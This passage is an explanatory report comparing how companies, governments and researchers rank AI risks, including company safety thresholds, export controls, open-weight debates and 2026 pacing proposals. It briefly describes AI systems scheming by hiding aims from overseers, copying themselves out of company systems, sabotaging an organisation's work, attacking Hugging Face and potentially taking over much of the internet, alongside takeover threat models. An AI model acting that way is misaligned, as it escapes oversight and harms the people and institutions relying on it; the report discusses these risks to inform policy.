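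Barnett and Scher think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and that this would probably end in extinction, though they refer readers to other work for the argument. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of optimists and pessimists, records eight speakers who reject the premise because they see AI as a tool without a will of its own. In their view, any danger to civilisation comes from the people using it.

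Some philosophers accept that AI could have goals but doubt that it would seek extreme power, since moderate power might serve most goals just as well and a takeover has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that these downsides would be small for a vastly superior AI, and that more resources would always help with an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure. They consider the takeover argument credible but not established. Someone who gives it little weight would still find that a halt is the safest option in the table, but would have much less reason to give up decades of benefits.

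Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a would-be dictator needs AI that reliably does what it is told, so research that prevents AI from taking over could make it easier for a person to seize power. They think many current training methods plausibly have this effect, though in principle some methods could avoid it. One answer would be a model that refuses to help seize power, but a model that can refuse its operators might also be harder to correct.

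### Restricting open-weight models

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking it not to restrict such models. In the letter, published by Microsoft (2026), the companies argue that open models encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

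Anthropic did not sign. In a statement for the company, Amodei accepted that open models can carry a higher risk of misuse, but he opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would reduce competition without removing the danger. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist by October.

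Stopping a dangerous model's release would do more to prevent misuse, but it would also concentrate power. Critics, including the administration's adviser David Sacks, say safety rules could entrench the largest companies (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more concerned about poorer countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips. For most other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to use capable AI without depending on a foreign provider.

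Gomes also expects restrictions to push users towards smugglers and unregulated providers, and cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under a year. Model files are easier to smuggle than chips, so this is a strong argument against trying to recall a published model. It is a weaker argument against preventing publication, because smugglers can't copy an unpublished model unless someone steals the weights.

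Reducing misuse can conflict with preventing the concentration of power, but less than it first appears. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would stay dangerous after a better one appeared, because misuse depends on what the model can do. Power depends on how a model compares with other people's models, so one that is several months out of date offers limited protection against a government or company that has the best one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills.

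Open models still protect users from high prices and losing access. Forethought suggests ways to spread power without giving everyone a copy of the model. A government could require the leading developer to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation as its best.

### Limiting chip sales

Amodei argues that denying chips to authoritarian states would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully. For example, if export controls lengthened the American lead from six months to twelve (these figures are invented), American companies could use six months for safety work and still be as far ahead as before. If they kept racing each other instead, the controls would do nothing for safety. Amodei therefore wants both the controls and a common legal framework for companies.

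Export controls on chips might reduce misuse by making it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of American law. But they might raise the risk of war by reducing China's stake in Taiwan's chip factories or by convincing China's leaders that they were falling behind permanently. A longer lead in AI would also concentrate power in the country that held it, and Amodei accepts that AI tools built to resist autocracies could create tyranny at home.

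How long controls can delay a rival is also disputed. An article in Just Security argues that they can still cause delay but no longer determine who leads, because open releases spread innovation around the world. As for tension, Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the November rule on remote access to chips came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. The two governments could evidently keep talking while the controls tightened, although this is weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis over Taiwan.

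### One project instead of several

Both supporters and opponents of government control worry about who would hold power. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave with a few oligarchs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a national project could be misused to undermine democracy. Nationalisation would take power from company owners, but it could put AI and the army under the same leader.

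Forethought's note, which its researchers call rough, follows a merger of Western projects through several channels:

- **Racing.** American companies would stop racing each other. China might speed up in response, however, and a project created to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.
- **Security.** One project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks.
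- **Power.** Fewer independent experts could expose wrongdoing or find a secret loyalty in a model. The project would also have less commercial reason to share its best AI with the public.

The note's researchers guess that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They have little confidence in that view, and say that a high enough risk of AI takeover could outweigh this concern. A single project could have checks and balances, but its leaders could reverse these policies more easily than they could remove a competitor. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that a careless project might damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

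Barnett and Scher also reject a national project, although they think loss of control is far more likely than Forethought's researchers do. This is some evidence that the objection holds under different rankings. But Barnett and Scher want a halt, whereas Forethought's researchers think regulation could make several competing projects reasonably safe.

### Risks and risk factors

A risk is a possible harm, such as a pandemic or a war, and a risk factor makes one or more harms more likely. Barnett and Scher treat racing as a risk factor and leave it out of their four core risks.

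In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues instead gave racing, which they called "competitive dynamics", a separate probability of catastrophe. That figure is useful as an estimate of how often a race might contribute to a catastrophe, but it overlaps with the figures for the harms that racing makes more likely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 4% from misuse, 6% from loss of control and 2% from war. Without a race, the figures would be 3%, 3% and 1%. Ending the race would remove five percentage points of risk, ignoring the small chance of two catastrophes together. Eliminating misuse would remove four, so ending the race would reduce risk more, even though the race would not appear on a list of catastrophes.

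Causal maps make this easier to see. Chin maps each risk as a path from a hazard, such as a model with weapons skills, to an event and then to its consequences. Chin calls anything else that helps cause the harm a "risk source". Racing would be one, with arrows to skipped safety tests and to distrust between governments. Chin draws a separate map for each risk, so a reader has to combine them to see everything that racing affects.

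A map that connects the risks still doesn't show which effects are largest. Forethought's diagram links a merger to AI takeover, the spread of dangerous technology and other outcomes, but some of its arrows could mean either an increase or a decrease. Feedback makes the effects even harder to estimate. If racing creates distrust and distrust leads to more racing, multiplying the probabilities along a single path will underestimate the danger.

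### Measures that help under most rankings

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) looks for policies that work across several possible futures. It describes three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but manageable technology, and that it could become autonomous and escape control. Its recommendations include better testing, model security, stronger defences and plans for crisis communication. The analysis relies mainly on the last two views, so it is a weaker test of whether the policies would be worthwhile if AI is mostly hype.

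The report's formula for risk, threat × vulnerability × consequence, gives one reason to combine such measures. Cutting each factor by a fifth would leave about 51% of the original risk (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), though each measure has its own weaknesses.

Better security probably helps under most rankings, because terrorists, criminals and rival states could all use a stolen model. Yet Barnett and Scher note that deterrence through mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt each other's projects. For those who don't rely on such deterrence, the main danger of tighter security is that secrecy also shields a project's leaders from scrutiny.

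Outside testing can reveal both dangerous skills and signs of misalignment. Amodei wants it to be compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He would exempt weaker models, which would partly answer the charge that the rule protects large companies. Even supporters of testing disagree over the details. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that required independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. Publishing the results could also intensify a race by showing who is ahead, and passing a test could create false confidence.

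DNA synthesis screening has few harmful side effects, but its benefits are narrow. It makes biological attacks by people harder and might hinder a hostile AI that needed to order DNA, but it would do almost nothing about war or dictatorship. Crisis communication between governments helps in a wider range of crises. It could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war whether the crisis began over chips, an election or a cyberattack, though it can't stop a government that has already decided to fight.

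Barnett and Scher propose a more ambitious measure, an "off switch" that would let governments halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They argue that even people who doubt the takeover argument should want it, because the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and other threats. But monitoring AI chips worldwide would give whoever controls it a great deal of power, which they concede could be abused for authoritarian ends. The case for an off switch therefore depends much more on how one ranks the risks than the case for DNA screening does.

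A measure that helps under every ranking can still be a poor choice, because another might reduce the total risk more for the same money. For example, suppose a broad measure cuts every risk by 1%, while a focused one costs the same and cuts loss of control by 10% but raises lock-in by 2%.

| Reduction in total expected harm | Broad measure | Focused measure |
|---|---|---|
| If loss of control is 50% of the harm and lock-in 25% | 1% | 4.5% |
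| If loss of control is 5% of the harm and lock-in 50% | 1% | −0.5% |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 1% | 2% |

The broad measure never does harm, but the focused one does twice as much good on average. A cautious government might still choose the broad measure, especially if the harm from lock-in could not be reversed. Either choice also depends on competent officials. Forethought's researchers make this point about the number of AI projects. The US government would have to do its job well to run a single project or to regulate competition, so the conditions that made one approach fail would probably make the other fail too.

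## How have priorities shifted, and who has acted on them?

Concern about AI first centred on superintelligence escaping human control. It moved towards biological weapons between 2023 and 2025, then returned in 2026 to loss of control, along with cyberattacks and the speed of development. Growing AI capabilities drove most of these changes. Politics explains several government decisions, while evidence of actual harm had little influence before 2026. Companies have mostly acted on dangers they can test for in a single model, so their safety policies set no threshold for war and address structural risks only indirectly.

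### From theory to an extinction warning

In the 2010s, the case for worrying about AI was mostly philosophical. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of a sudden takeover, but nobody could test the idea because no system capable of one existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei helped write, brought the discussion closer to real machine learning. One problem it described was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase in order to clean faster.

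ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the subject urgent. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* predicted that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and suggested that developers could agree to limit the annual growth in capabilities. Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

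People who feared an engineered virus and people who feared an AI takeover could both sign the statement, because it didn't require them to agree on how extinction might happen. That made it easy to support but useless for ranking the two risks. GPT-4 hadn't caused a disaster, and the warnings were prompted by the jump in capability.

### The rise of biological misuse

Biological misuse was a more specific risk for companies and governments to act on. In July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate committee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. That November, governments at the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

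Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the October 2024 version, in which either of two abilities could trigger the stricter ASL-3 safeguards: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or doing AI research autonomously.

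*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that version, points out that the policy left cyber operations for further investigation and didn't address scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The 2023 version was at least meant to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, so loss of control had become less prominent in the policy.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company hadn't shown that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a weapon, but the model's better test results meant the company could no longer confidently rule that out. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology.

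Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two main reasons for focusing on biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the obstacles that used to protect people. Neither reason is about AI, so the models' rising scores explain when the safeguards were introduced. By July 2025, every safety framework published by a frontier developer mentioned biological risk. Even so, Anthropic called a biological catastrophe improbable and said its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

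Biological misuse was probably also easier to put first because it was easier to measure. Researchers could give models and virologists the same questions, but they had no similar test for a gradual loss of human influence. As late as October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that Anthropic's policy had so far applied mainly to people misusing models. Its commitments on misalignment were for more capable future models.

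In Britain, politics had a clearer influence. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on crime and national security, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government cited no new evidence that bias mattered less. The change probably had more to do with its desire for investment and good relations with a new American administration that disliked talk of AI safety. The institute still studies loss of control, and its tests of Mythos 5 produced some of the most worrying evidence about that risk.

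### Company policies as rankings

A company's safety policy roughly ranks AI risks, because with each threshold the company commits staff and money to one danger rather than another. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with the frameworks OpenAI adopted in April 2025 and Google DeepMind adopted in September 2025.

| Danger | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
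|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under study | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | Yes | Under study | Exploratory |
| Manipulation | No | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 |
| War or concentration of power | No | No | No |

Anthropic's first biological threshold covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known kind of weapon. The second concerns new weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19, and a model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic estimates that only hundreds of these specialists exist.

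The misalignment threshold applies once an organisation relies so heavily on AI that a model could secretly sabotage its work and make a later catastrophe much more likely. A model meets the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If computing power and algorithms each normally bring a threefold improvement in a year, the usual annual gain is:

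3 × 3 = 9 times

Two years of progress in one would then be:

9 × 9 = 81 times

Anthropic's thresholds no longer cover nuclear and radiological weapons, but they now include misalignment. OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion, which it now handles through other rules, a few months before Google added one for harmful manipulation. The evidence about persuasion can't have supported both decisions in the same year, so the difference more likely reflects the companies' views on what a safety framework is for.

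Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is harder to defend. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough by themselves, but he thinks a company has to deal with them in practice. OpenAI's threshold has already had an effect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Anthropic still addresses cyber risk without a threshold, as it funds cyber research and tracks hackers who use Claude.

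Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to hold back an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't technically crossed one. If he is right, the policies are a better guide to what companies worry about than to what they will do.

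In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change to its policy. Earlier versions had committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow by itself. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Competition therefore weakened the company's commitments on the risks for which the policy sets thresholds, although the policy sets no threshold for competition itself.

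### Why war has no threshold

Thresholds suit dangers that a developer can find by testing a model and reduce by changing or withholding it. OpenAI's 2025 framework made some of this explicit by tracking only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A war over Taiwan would be severe, but testing a model can't show how likely it is. There is also no agreed way to measure a gradual loss of human influence, which might be impossible to remedy.

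Anthropic gives concentration of power as a reason for its policy's threshold on automated research, which it fears could rapidly change the balance of power between countries. Once a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that even a developer's chief executive can't get around. These controls would address one of the routes to a coup that Forethought described, but would do little about economic pressure to replace workers and officials. In a comment on *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the post's author notes that the research section of Anthropic's latest risk report covers power shifts and loss of control but not job losses, which the company studies separately.

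### Four threats side by side

The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is unusual because it rates several threats on the same verbal scale.

| Threat | How the harm would come about | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical or biological weapons | A moderately well-funded team uses AI to go beyond known weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups use AI to obtain them | Very low but not negligible |
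| Sabotage | An AI model tampers with the work of an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or makes AI harder to control | Very low |

If these ratings are read as a ranking, new weapons come first. But the ratings assume Anthropic's own models and safeguards, so they don't describe the risk from the whole industry. They also have no numbers, so "very low" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another.

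The report roughly compares sabotage with the other threats by treating it as something that makes them more likely. If sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, it would add half as much expected harm as the other causes do. For example, if other causes gave a 2% chance of catastrophe, sabotage would raise it to 3%. Anthropic therefore gives sabotage high priority even though it might not kill anyone directly.

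By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for sabotage, which it now called misalignment, to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it was less certain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says the company rated automated research "low" too. Anthropic's most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models. METR had already concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report didn't adequately support the "very low" rating for this risk.

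The August report also revised the February rating for known weapons, because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its biological filters. A ranking based on risk after safeguards depends on whether the safeguards are switched on, so the gap was enough to make the rating wrong, even without any change in the models or the attackers.

Outside checks on these ratings are still limited. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR kept its conclusions unchanged.

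### Official lists

Governments have drawn up lists much like those of the companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code also asks signatories to look for other risks to public safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An assessment can therefore cover structural harms, but only if the developer identifies them.

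*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds roughly the same four concerns in policies around the world. The article also promotes a proposal for a global agreement on those four risks, and emphasising consensus helps its case. Governments that list the same danger can still rank it differently.

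American AI policy changed between administrations, but biological risk was evidently a priority that both parties could support. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest models and set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration's AI plan that July still called for investment in biosecurity and DNA screening.

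The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 focuses on cybersecurity instead. It directs agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and it rejects compulsory licensing. The arrangement is voluntary for political reasons. The focus probably shifted to cybersecurity because frontier models had become capable enough that hostile states were already using them to automate attacks.

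China's policies overlap with this list. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has created a separate tier for advanced systems, with a threshold near the 10^26 operations that California uses. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says that cyberattacks and biological misuse deserve particular attention, and that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts also cover loss of control. These are a scholar's views and don't show what the Chinese government prioritizes.

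Xiao also describes how an AI failure could lead to war. If a model accidentally attacked another country's network, that country's government might think the attack was deliberate. The White House later announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. Official lists still don't include war as a separate risk, but the hotline is one of the few measures aimed at preventing it.

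### Money and careers

Philanthropists paid for work on loss of control years before most governments took an interest. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made advanced AI a major focus in 2016 and committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In early 2025, it offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. It has also funded biosecurity for around a decade, and continued to do so as its interest in AI grew.

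Funding may have influenced the ranking as well as followed it. Donors already worried about misaligned AI supported researchers who then produced more arguments and evidence about it. This is one reason to be careful about treating the number of papers on a risk as a measure of its importance, though it doesn't make the research wrong.

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, and that the field had spent about $50 million in 2020. In March 2025, it decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI might come by 2030. It also published career advice that year on gradual disempowerment and extreme concentration of power. This gave structural risks more prominence than any of the three companies' frameworks gives them.

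These sums are hard to compare with spending on war or pandemics, because armed forces and health ministries spend vastly more, but mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Counting all of that money would make work on AI-assisted pandemics look well funded even if very little went to the risk that AI adds. The 2022 figures are also too old to show how neglected loss of control is today, because AI companies have since hired many more safety researchers.

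### The turn to pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his September call for a slowdown: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That danger is as much a loss-of-control risk as a cyber risk.

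Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore changed his mind mainly about when a slowdown would be useful, not about whether loss of control mattered.

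The essay proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordinating among democracies, and then attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since supported similar steps across the industry.

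On 30 November, Anthropic went further, announcing that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to the September essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

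In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejects a full pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that federal law should leave states free to set stricter rules. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are too low to justify its strategy of staying near the frontier to raise other developers' standards, since staying there also speeds up the race.

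The delay itself may have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, less than 1% of the extra year that Amodei hoped for. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei and Lifland agree that losing control is a major danger, and differ mainly over how long it will take to learn to prevent it.

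In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

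Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to 1/4, its perplexity would fall to 4. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that companies can compare on the same text. But it doesn't measure skill in virology separately from skill in poetry, and later training could make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

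These proposals partly reflect a new ranking. Anthropic's policy still mostly left loss of control for the future in 2025, but that risk is now the main public argument for slowing down. Slowing down would also give people more time to prepare for biological attacks and cyberattacks, so a company could support it without deciding which risk is greatest. Anthropic hasn't demoted misuse, since it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. War hasn't risen in the ranking in the same way, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips although they could make conflict with China more likely.

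A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This is stronger evidence of a change in priorities than an essay or a six-week delay, because skilled researchers are scarce and each transfer slows capabilities work.
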